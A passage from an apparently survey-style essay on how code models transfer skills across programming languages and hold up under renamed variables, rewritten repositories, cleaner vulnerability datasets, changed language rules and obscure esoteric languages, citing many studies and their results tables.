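Baltaji and colleagues found much more transfer than there was in the reinforcement-learning experiment. They fine-tuned CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter model, on one source language at a time and tested it on up to 41 target languages. They used four tasks. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two programs do the same thing, and in error detection, whether a program compiles or loads. In topic labelling, it identifies the techniques a problem requires, such as sorting. In code repair, it restores a program after the researchers have inserted, removed or replaced some of its tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

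One way to compare such results is to ask how much of the gain from training in the target language a model gets by training in a different one. If b is the score before fine-tuning, c the score after training in other languages and a the score after training in the target language, this share is

(c − b) / (a − b).

The share is 100% if the language of the training data makes no difference, and 0% if training in another language does not help. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column applies the formula to them.

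| Task | Before fine-tuning | Trained in another language | Trained in the target language | Share of gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 69% |
| Code repair | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 67% |
| Error detection | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 55% |
| Topic labelling | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 92% |

In every task, more than half of the gain carried over to other languages. But CodeT5 had not been trained for any of these tasks, so part of the gain came from learning what kind of answer to give, which is the same for every language. Also, the code repair score measures how closely the output matches the original text, and a model can score well by copying most of its input. Baltaji and colleagues did not run the repaired programs because there were too many languages.

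A larger model that could already do the task gained less. Baltaji and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, three correct functions in one language and asked it to complete a function in another. Wu and colleagues point out that this often worked worse than giving no examples. CodeT5 probably benefited so much from other languages partly because it still had to learn the whole task. Llama needed help only with writing the target language, and examples in a different language offer little of that.

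### Log statements

A more recent study, *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (Kusama, Shu and colleagues, 2026), shows substantial transfer in a task that involves some writing. The model had to restore a missing log statement, a line that records what a program is doing so that developers can trace a fault later. The researchers removed one such line from each of many functions taken from GitHub. The model had to choose where the line belongs, how serious the event is (an error or a warning, for example) and what the message should be. An answer counted as correct only if all three matched the original exactly.

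They fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 24,000 examples in one language, and tested every copy in all five languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the share of the gain, calculated as before.

| Target language | Before fine-tuning | Trained in other languages (average) | Trained in the target language | Share of gain carried over | Best other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
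| Java | 3.5 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 74% | Python |
| Python | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 71% | Java |
| JavaScript | 11.8 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 63% | TypeScript |
| TypeScript | 6.5 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 73% | Python |
| C# | 6.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100% | JavaScript |

Training on the target language worked best for every language except C#, where training on JavaScript did slightly better. Performance on JavaScript dropped the most when models were trained on other languages, by about six points, even though TypeScript is closely related to it. Apart from the target language itself, Python and Java were each other's best training source despite looking quite different, so similar syntax does not explain the whole pattern.

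Some of the remaining gap comes from conventions that a model cannot infer from another language. In error-handling blocks, 78.8% of JavaScript log statements are marked as errors, compared with 44.7% in Python. The right answer for similar code therefore differs between the languages, which is a form of concept shift.

The prompts may have made transfer easier. They included one similar function with its log statement filled in, and in the main experiments this example came from the target language. If Kusama and colleagues did the same in the transfer test, every model saw an example of how log statements are written in the target language.

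They also trained a single model on all five languages together. With 24,000 examples in total, it averaged 13.1%, compared with 15.1% for separate models that each had 24,000 examples in their own language. With 24,000 examples from each language, or 120,000 in total, the joint model averaged 15.9%. Data from other languages was therefore a good substitute for missing data in the target language. But when the target language already had 24,000 examples, adding four times as many from other languages raised the average by less than one point.

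### Further training on Python

Developers have often given multilingual code models extra training on Python, which is another way to test transfer. To measure the effect on other languages, they need the same problems in each language. *MultiPL-E* (2022) automatically translates Python benchmark problems, including their tests and terminology, so that "list" becomes "vector" in a C++ problem. The model's program then runs against the translated tests.

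In Meta's *Code Llama* (2023), extra training on Python had little effect on performance in C++, Java, PHP, TypeScript, C# and Bash. The two smaller Python versions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did slightly better in these languages than the ordinary models of the same size, and the largest did slightly worse.

The open model *StarCoder* (2023) is StarCoderBase with further training on Python, and it stayed competitive with StarCoderBase in most other languages. In both model families, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment, Python practice brought no large general gain in other languages. The results for the two families also show that specialising in Python need not make a model much worse at other languages.

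Python code that does not improve a model's performance in Python can still help it in another language once translated. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) describes a set of 133,668 tested Python functions. Fine-tuning on translations of such functions improved models in languages with little training data. Fine-tuning the smallest StarCoderBase on the Python functions themselves barely changed its pass@1 in Python, which went from 15.1% to 15.0%. The researchers suggest that the model had already seen this Python code several times in pretraining. The translations contained the same algorithms, so they probably helped mostly by showing how to express those algorithms in the new language.

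### Which languages help each other?

Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, grouped programming languages by how similarly a model encodes them. They had GPT-4o write 100 short programs for each of 21 features, such as loops and error handling, in 19 languages, and averaged the model's encodings of the programs in each language. The languages fell into six families. C, C++, Java and Swift formed one, and Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript formed another. Go was the most similar to the other languages on average, and Haskell the least.

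To see whether the distances predict transfer, the researchers fine-tuned StarCoderBase on 1,500 Java or Python programs with English descriptions. They then tested it on describing and searching for programs in Kotlin, Swift, AppleScript and Haskell. As predicted from the distances, Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java, and AppleScript gained more from Python. But scores rose by at least 4.9% of their original value for every pair of languages, even with Haskell as the target, so similarity affected only the size of the gain. As with CodeT5, some of the improvement may come from learning the task, since the model has to relate code to English in every language.

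The families are only a rough guide, because similar languages such as Kotlin and Java can be in different families. Baltaji and colleagues found that language history was also a poor guide to choosing a source. Surprisingly, Haskell was the best source for recognising equivalent programs in COBOL. A statistical model that used many properties of each pair of languages did better at choosing sources. For CodeT5, the most useful properties on average were how many keywords and names the two languages' programs shared. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on shared surface features, though this correlation doesn't prove it.

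In pretraining, by contrast, the model starts with no knowledge of either language. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 128 billion tokens. Half were in one language, and the other half either repeated the same data or came from a second language. They measured loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better, on new code in the first language.

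Java benefited most from adding a second language. Its loss was about 20% lower with added C# (0.718) than with repeated Java (0.903). Adding TypeScript lowered JavaScript's loss from 0.542 to 0.517. Only Java lowered the loss on Python, by 0.010. The other five languages raised it by 0.007 to 0.021. The effect was asymmetric, since adding Python lowered the loss on Java by 0.054 and on JavaScript by 0.030.

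The comparison is biased towards mixing languages because the alternative was to train on the same code twice. It doesn't show that adding C# improves a model's Java predictions more than adding the same amount of new Java would. The Java result is also odd, because Yang and colleagues estimate from separate experiments that Java is inherently more predictable than JavaScript, yet the Java-only model had a much higher loss than the JavaScript-only model. Something about the Java data or the training run may have left unusual room for improvement.

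### Pairing programs during pretraining

Yang and colleagues also tested parallel programs at a much larger scale. They trained models on a trillion tokens, mostly code in seven languages. In one version of the training data, the programs appeared in random order. In the other, each document paired a Python program with its equivalent in another language, in either order, so no document paired two non-Python languages.

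Pairing made the models better at predicting translations between Python and the other languages. It also helped with the 30 directions that had no paired examples, such as Java to Go. The researchers suggest that the models use Python as an implicit bridge. Pairing with Python could instead give all the languages more similar representations, and better predictions alone don't show which explanation is right.

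The benefit is less clear for writing programs from a description. The table gives pass@1 percentages on MultiPL-E for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Language | Random order | Paired programs |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 34.2 | 26.2 |
| Java | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| JavaScript | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| TypeScript | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| C# | 37.3 | 32.9 |
| Average | 32.5 | 33.8 |

The average rises by 1.3 points, but only because Java's score more than doubles. The average of the other four languages falls from 36.9% to 34.2%. Each language has only about 160 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gain in Java is too large for that. At smaller sizes, pairing raises the average by 0.3 to 3.5 points, again with most of the gain in Java.

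These results support a narrower conclusion than Yang and colleagues' claim that pairing is the best way to organise multilingual code. Pairing clearly helps a model translate between programming languages, and it can substantially improve the model's performance in a language it has learned badly. Its effect on languages the model already writes well is small or possibly negative. Parallel-SFT did not lower scores in Python, but it used far fewer parallel programs and introduced them at a later stage of training.

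### Detecting machine-written code in new languages

Transfer can also fail in classification when the training data cover few languages and only one kind of program. In one task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, detectors had to decide whether a person or a language model had written a piece of code. The training programs were 91% Python, 5% C++ and 4% Java, and all solved algorithmic problems. The test added JavaScript, C#, PHP, Go and C, as well as research and production code.

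*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a detector built on UniXcoder, a small pretrained code model. To keep it from relying on features of particular languages, Chauhan and Nur replaced names and values with generic markers during training, hid 15% of the tokens at random and inserted stray text into some programs. The detector's macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages over the two classes, was 0.993 on held-out data like the training set but 0.845 on the test set.

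The new languages can't account for the whole drop, because the type of program also changed. At least 42% of the test programs were in Python, Java or C++, and another third were snippets whose language wasn't identified, many mixed with ordinary text. Chauhan and Nur tested the effect of removing parts of their method only on data like the training set, so it is unknown which parts helped with new languages.

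The detector recognised 93.8% of the machine-written programs but only 76.0% of the human-written ones. The programs it misclassified included a very concise human-written one and a machine-written one with tutorial-style comments. Such habits of style vary between languages and kinds of project, so they are a weak basis for detection outside the training data.

### Transfer and the scores of current models

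*McEval* (2024) tests code models on writing, explaining and completing programs in 40 languages. Like MultiPL-E, it measures how well a trained model handles each language. A high score does not show that the skill transferred from another language, since the model may have trained on plenty of code in both.

The amount of training data in each language only partly explains the differences between scores. For StarCoderBase, it accounted for between 40% and 51% of the variation in pass@1, depending on the stage of training. In the last fifth of training, scores improved only in languages with at least about a gigabyte of data. *StarCoder* reports that accuracy in R, a language for statistics, dropped during this period, mostly because of small errors such as unhandled edge cases.

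The leading models of 2026 program far better than any model in these experiments. The Llama model that Wu and colleagues trained solved only about 12% of contest problems in Python, and it did not reason at length before answering. They expect parallel programs to help larger reasoning models too, but have not tested this. Their result shows that further training in one language can fail to improve a small model's performance in another language it already knows, but it does not imply that current models write poor Go or Ruby.

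## Do code models fail when only names, projects or conventions change?

Code models can lose accuracy even when the programming language stays the same. Coding agents from 2026 usually lose a few points at most when the code around a problem is rewritten without changing what that code does. Scores fall much further when a test uses a cleaner dataset or changes the rules of the language. A score may also fall because the change removed information or because the original test was faulty, so a drop does not always mean that the model relied on surface cues.

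### Renaming variables

The two functions below do the same thing.

```python
def total_price(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price * (1 - discount)
    return total
```

```python
def method1(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    for var4 in var1:
        var3 += var4 * (1 - var2)
    return var3
```

Both versions return 15.0 when given the numbers 10 and 20 and a discount of 0.5. A model needs only the operations, which are identical, to predict this output, but it needs the names to explain what the function is for, since nothing in the second version shows that the numbers are prices.

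Early neural program-analysis models were sensitive to such edits. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) applied six kinds of behaviour-preserving edit and found that the predictions of three types of network often changed. Networks with more training data, or more information about how the parts of a program depend on each other, sometimes did better. Older program-repair models have the same weakness. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), renaming local variables lowered the success rate of models such as CodeT5 by 50.5% to 57.3%, even with ten attempts per bug.

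Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models on explaining programs and predicting their output. They first asked for summaries of Python classes and had GPT-4o score each summary against a reference. When they replaced the names with uninformative ones, GPT-4o's score for its own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper in the original code, but after the renaming it only described the grid updates line by line. On contest programs, where most names are already only a letter or two long, no model lost more than 5.6 points.

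Much of the loss on the classes probably comes from missing information, since a person would also find Minesweeper harder to recognise without the names. But models do not always use the information that remains. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that random names cut the summary score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by 15.2%, but by only 0.3% when the model also received a graph of the program's structure. The renamed programs therefore still contained enough information for a good summary, partly because calls to outside libraries kept their names.

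Renaming should not affect how well a model predicts a program's output. Le and colleagues tested this on 96 fairly complex contest programs with four kinds of new names: numbered placeholders, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that suggest the wrong behaviour. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
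|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every model did worse with every kind of new name, and look-alike names did more damage than misleading ones for all four models. If the models were simply relying on what names mean, misleading names should have done the most damage. Look-alike names may make variables hard to keep apart, which would trouble people too. On 37 programs built around classes, however, misleading names did more damage than look-alike ones for two of the four models.

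Familiar names can also prompt a memorised answer. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On the contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 3 times with misleading ones. DeepSeek V3 never did it, but still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names, so memorised outputs cannot explain the whole effect of renaming.

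Changing the names in code can hurt one strong model much more than another. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python functions with common names taken from other projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.

GPT-5.2's near-perfect score seems to depend on seeing the benchmark exactly as published, perhaps because it had memorised some of the answers. It also scored only 76.2% when Spiess and colleagues kept the functions and inputs but changed the prompt to ask the model to watch for types and errors, and 79.6% when they kept the original prompt and functions but changed the inputs. The experiment therefore does not show that GPT-5.2 relied on the names in particular.

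### Coding agents in rewritten repositories

Predicting outputs is an artificial task. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents, which search files, edit code and run commands over many steps, on 54 real problems from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The agents tried to fix each problem in the original repository and in rewritten copies. For each copy, a program chose three of 14 kinds of edit and applied them at random places. Some edits resemble ordinary tidying, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an if-statement, while others add code that never runs.

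An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same code, so the researchers needed many runs. For each problem, they ran the agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 different copies. If there are R runs on copies in total and K runs on each copy, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² measures how much the agent's chance of success varies between copies, and ν is the average variance of a single run on a given copy. The variance is smallest when K is 1, so a fixed budget goes further on new copies than on repeated runs of the same ones.

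The study combined four models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model acts as an agent) and two benchmarks. The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the fall was statistically significant in 6. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. Three problems accounted for about two thirds of that fall, and the same model and scaffold lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Costs rose more consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, successful fixes cost between 4.0% and 22.9% more in the rewritten copies, depending on the model and scaffold.

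Not all of this comes from reliance on surface form. Some edits planted unused code containing words from the problem description, and in one case Opus 4.5 searched for one of those words and got many irrelevant results. A human developer could make the same mistake. Mahmud and colleagues point out that random edits give only a lower bound on the damage, because edits chosen to cause failures could do more. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for its successors.

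### Unseen projects

Besides variable names, projects differ in their classes, libraries and coding conventions. Py150, the code-completion task in WILDS, measures how much these differences affect a model's accuracy. A model trains on Python files from some repositories, then predicts the next token in new files from the same repositories and from others. Koh and colleagues focused on the names of classes and methods. CodeGPT, a small language model, predicted 75.4% of these names correctly in new files from the repositories it had trained on and 67.9% in files from other repositories.

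Part of this 7.5-point loss comes from missing information. If a project defines a method called `flush_ledger`, a model that has never seen the project can hardly guess the name unless it appears earlier in the file. The two sets of test files also come from different repositories, so the new ones may be harder to predict. Some of the loss probably also comes from the model's reliance on cues tied to particular projects. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2024 study of this project bias, in which constraining what the model learns in training (regularisation) improved results on other projects.

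This comparison would be hard to repeat with the leading models of 2026, because outsiders cannot tell which public repositories were absent from the models' training data. An agent can also recover much of the missing information by searching the repository for a method's name.

### Vulnerability detectors on cleaner data

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a security flaw. These detectors also have trouble with new projects, as *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) notes of earlier work on the dataset DiverseVul. They can do even worse on a new dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, fine-tuned StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a large and popular dataset called BigVul. They measured its F1 score,

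F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of its warnings that are correct and R is the share of vulnerable functions it finds. The model scored 68.3% on BigVul's own test set but 3.1% on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset that they had built.

The first score was unreliable because many of BigVul's labels are wrong. A function was labelled vulnerable if it was changed in a commit (a recorded set of changes) that fixed a vulnerability, but such commits often change other functions too. In an earlier manual check, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. Ding and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were identical, apart from spacing, to functions in the training set.

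PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if a commit changed only that function or a public vulnerability database points to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates, and they used the most recent commits for testing so that a detector could not learn from code newer than the test code.

The move from BigVul to PrimeVul is partly a concept shift, because cleaning the data also changed the task. A model trained on BigVul largely learns which functions developers edit while fixing a vulnerability, whereas a model tested on PrimeVul has to identify which functions are themselves vulnerable.

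Vulnerable functions are also rarer after the relabelling, and this lowers F1 by itself. A detector that finds 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of the others has an F1 of 67% if 10% of functions are vulnerable, but 53% if only 3% are. Accuracy would hide the problem. StarCoder2 reached 97.1% accuracy on PrimeVul, while a program that called every function safe would reach 97.3%.

Bad data cannot explain the whole failure, because StarCoder2 scored only 18.1% even after training on PrimeVul itself. Ding and colleagues also tested it on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which shared at least 80% of their text. The model judged both functions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and called both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on these pairs, even when it reasoned step by step. These results are stronger evidence that the models relied on surface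 text, because the correct answer depends on a small difference in the text.

Even so, a single function does not always contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of the functions labeled vulnerable in VulnPatchPairs, an earlier set of such pairs that Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme built from an existing dataset. They judged only 36% of the labels correct. In another 24% of cases, a security-related commit had changed the function, but either the flaw was spread across several functions or the change only kept the code consistent with a fix elsewhere.

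All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that GPT-oss-120B, a newer open model, still missed many vulnerabilities when it saw only part of a program. But the leading models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so neither study is a good guide to how well they would perform on PrimeVul.

### From ordinary bugs to cross-language bugs

Code may also contain a kind of bug that a detector wasn't trained on. Cross-language bugs arise where code in one language calls code in another, for example when Python passes a C library a number of the wrong type. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs*, trained five small models on bugs within single languages, then tested them on Python and Java functions that interact with another language. Half of these functions were labelled buggy, so guessing would be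 right about 50% of the time.

UniXcoder, the best of the five models on cross-language bugs, reached 49.7% accuracy after training on single-language bugs from CodeNet and 50.2% after training on CVEfixes, a collection of vulnerabilities and their fixes. Training on cross-language bugs raised its accuracy to 71.7%. The other four models scored close to 50% after training on either single-language dataset.

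The models may seem to have transferred nothing because they learned little to begin with. The comparison does not include their scores on single-language bugs, and Ding and colleagues list only 51.7% of the vulnerable labels in CVEfixes as correct. The labels for cross-language bugs may be unreliable too, because Li and colleagues used much the same method as BigVul, labelling the old version of a function as buggy if it contained cross-language code and a bug-fixing commit changed it.

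When a Python or Java function called a C library, the dataset also left out the library's code, so some bugs may have been impossible to identify from the function alone. The study shows that these models needed training on cross-language examples, but it does not establish why.

### Lists that start at one

A test can also change the rules of a language and tell the model about the change. In Python, the first item in a list has index 0, so `["a", "b", "c"][1]` evaluates to `"b"`. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models to work in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that indices start at 1. In ThonPy, the same expression evaluates to `"a"`.

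The models had to predict the outputs of 113 programs in each language. The researchers also gave the models much simpler tasks, such as picking one item from a list, to check that they had understood the new rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked the models to think step by step.

| Model | Programs in Python | Programs in ThonPy | Simple check in ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|
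| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 37.3 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude often failed the simple check, so they may not have understood the rule. GPT-4 usually passed it but still lost almost 49 points on the full programs. Its pass@1 also fell from 82.5% to 40.5% when it had to write ThonPy for 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail under the new rule.

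The prompt stated the rule, so the change removed no information. Wu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. For GPT-4, occasional slips could explain much of the drop. If it applied the rule correctly 90.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get eleven uses in a row right about 35% of the time. GPT-4 kept a similar share of its Python accuracy in ThonPy (34%), and a program with a loop can easily use an index eleven times. Even if each slip was a lapse into ordinary Python, GPT-4 could have a general method that it applied unreliably.

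These scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reuses the switch to one-based indexing as one of several tasks. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test on newer models, changing the meaning of many symbols at once. They gave 11 models programs in a small language based on C, with formal rules for executing them.

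In one version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the symbols. A model that does poorly only because it learned the symbols' usual meanings should do better with the letters, which have no usual meaning to override.

When symbols had their usual meanings, the best models correctly predicted the final values of the variables in up to 90% of programs. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complex. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on learned associations with familiar symbols instead of the rules in the prompt. But part of the drop comes from the more complex programs, which would be harder under any rules. Most models never wrote out a full step-by-step execution correctly, and the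 best did so only 35% of the time.

Such long answers make it hard to tell where the models go wrong. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a simpler task, again with swapped and unfamiliar symbols. The model predicts whether a program finishes normally or breaks a rule, and which rule it breaks. Poor results on short programs would suggest that models misapply the changed rules and do not just lose track over many steps.

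## Can current models program in languages they have hardly seen?

The strongest coding agents of spring 2026 solved almost every problem in a set of very obscure programming languages when they could run their code and keep files. Without those tools, models solved few of the same problems. GPT-5.4, the model behind the best of these agents, solved at most 5%.

### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

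An esoteric programming language is one invented as a joke or an experiment. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses 80 problems in five such languages. The problems range from adding two numbers to counting the out-of-order pairs in a list. All five languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation that Python can. The benchmark appeared in March, and the figures here come from its May revision.

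The table shows how many GitHub repositories carry each language's tag, and the best score of any model. Python's tag has 684,596 repositories.

| Language | How programs work | Repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and execution can run in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
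| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to functions | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and its dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5 |

The two programs below both read two digits, such as 34, and print their sum if it is less than ten. The first is in Python and the second in Brainfuck.

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
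```

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. A comma reads a character into the current cell, and the arrows move one cell right or left. The loop `[<+>-]` adds one to the first cell and subtracts one from the second until the second is zero. Computers store the character 0 as the number 48, 1 as 49 and so on, so the total is 48 too high. The second loop corrects this by subtracting 8 six times, and the full stop prints the result. The benchmark's own addition problem includes negative numbers and sums above 255, and handling these takes far more code.

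Sharma and Chopra tested five models with five prompting methods. In the simplest, the model received the language's documentation and the problem, then wrote a program. The second method added three solved examples. In the third, the researchers ran the program on the problem's six tests and showed the model the results, and the model could revise the program up to five times. The fourth added a critic, a separate model call that explained the errors. The fifth divided the work between a planner, a coder and a critic. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests.

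Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting each solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The best result in an esoteric language came from GPT-5.4, which solved 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98 when given test results as feedback. No model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems in any esoteric language. Adding solved examples raised the total across all models and esoteric languages from 26 to 31 correct programs out of 2,000.

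### The explanation from scarce data

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to scarce training data. In an earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, they concluded that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model learned in training rather than teach it anything new. But three short examples of easy programs are a weak test of that claim.

Sharma and Chopra also found two kinds of failure. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid, but many gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra link this difference to scarcity as well, but their repository counts don't fit that explanation, because Whitespace, one of the other three languages, has more repositories than Befunge-98.

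The models' score of zero on Whitespace may be partly due to the test. The language is supposed to ignore visible characters, but Sharma and Chopra report that their interpreter, the program that runs the code, rejected them. Models often added formatting marks or a sentence of English, despite being told not to. Even if the interpreter had ignored the visible characters, this added text would usually have broken the program, because its spaces count as code.

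### The same problems with tools

In June, a team with some of the same members gave the problems to six coding agents (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). They tested the agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

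| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

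The number of problems each agent solved in any language varied by no more than two across three separate sessions. The same agents' scores are much closer together on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from popular Python projects. All six score between 73.0% and 79.6%, and Kimi K2.5 scores higher than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

GPT-5.4 xhigh took part in both studies. Even counting only its best prompting method for each language, it had solved 16 of the 320 problems in these four languages in EsoLang-Bench. As an agent it solved 319. Kimi K2.5 went from 3 to 36, and 25 of the 36 were in Whitespace. (The comparison for Kimi is less certain, because the June study lists the model it ran as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which is the name of an earlier Kimi model.)

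Several things changed between the studies at once.

| | EsoLang-Bench | June study |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | A complete program in one reply | Files that the agent could edit over many steps |
| Testing | None, or up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited runs on inputs of the agent's choice |
| Official tests | Feedback included the inputs and correct outputs | Three submissions, with inputs and correct outputs hidden |
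| Earlier work | Each problem started afresh | Code and notes stayed available for all 80 problems |
| Other languages | Not available for running code | The agent could write and run Python |
| Brainfuck instructions | Commands, sample programs and general pitfalls | Also standard code patterns and a warning about reading numbers |

The warning explained that the digit 5 arrives as the character code 53. Sharma and Chopra give an example from EsoLang-Bench in which a model's first attempt at addition failed because the model overlooked this. The agents also had a disadvantage, since they had to invent their own test cases, while models in EsoLang-Bench could see the official ones after their first program failed.

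### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote little Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. They wrote Python programs that produced the code, a technique known as metaprogramming, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. A much simplified example is:

```python
def move(steps):
    return ">" * steps if steps >= 0 else "<" * -steps

def add_into(source, target):
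    there = move(target - source)
    back = move(source - target)
    return "[" + there + "+" + back + "-]"
```

Calling `add_into(1, 0)` produces `[<+>-]`, the first loop in the Brainfuck program above. If the two cells are 50 places apart, the function outputs the right number of arrows, which are easy to miscount by hand.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly. On the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, its handwritten 1,884-character program failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the current cell and stored numbers as separate decimal digits. The library produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests, and Opus 4.6 reused the library for later problems. Python was not essential, since Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems when it generated code from Python, 63 from JavaScript and 55 from Rust.

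When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. They describe the rest of the set-up as unchanged, but note in an appendix that the ban also removed the command line, which agents normally used to test their programs. Some of the drop may therefore come from having fewer ways to test. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems under the ban, compared with at most 5 in EsoLang-Bench, so generators do not explain the whole improvement.

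The researchers then tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents in two ways. The first was written advice, based on Opus 4.6's work, to build a generator, store numbers as digits and test thoroughly. The second added a library of working helper code, but no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Advice | Advice and library |
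|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice had already given Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini the idea, so their trouble was evidently in building reliable tools. For Brainfuck, the library also supplied arithmetic on numbers with several digits, which is the hardest part of many problems. Haiku 4.5 could not make use of the library. More test runs did not help Haiku 4.5 either, whereas Opus 4.6 solved more problems when it could run more tests.

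### Transfer or avoidance?

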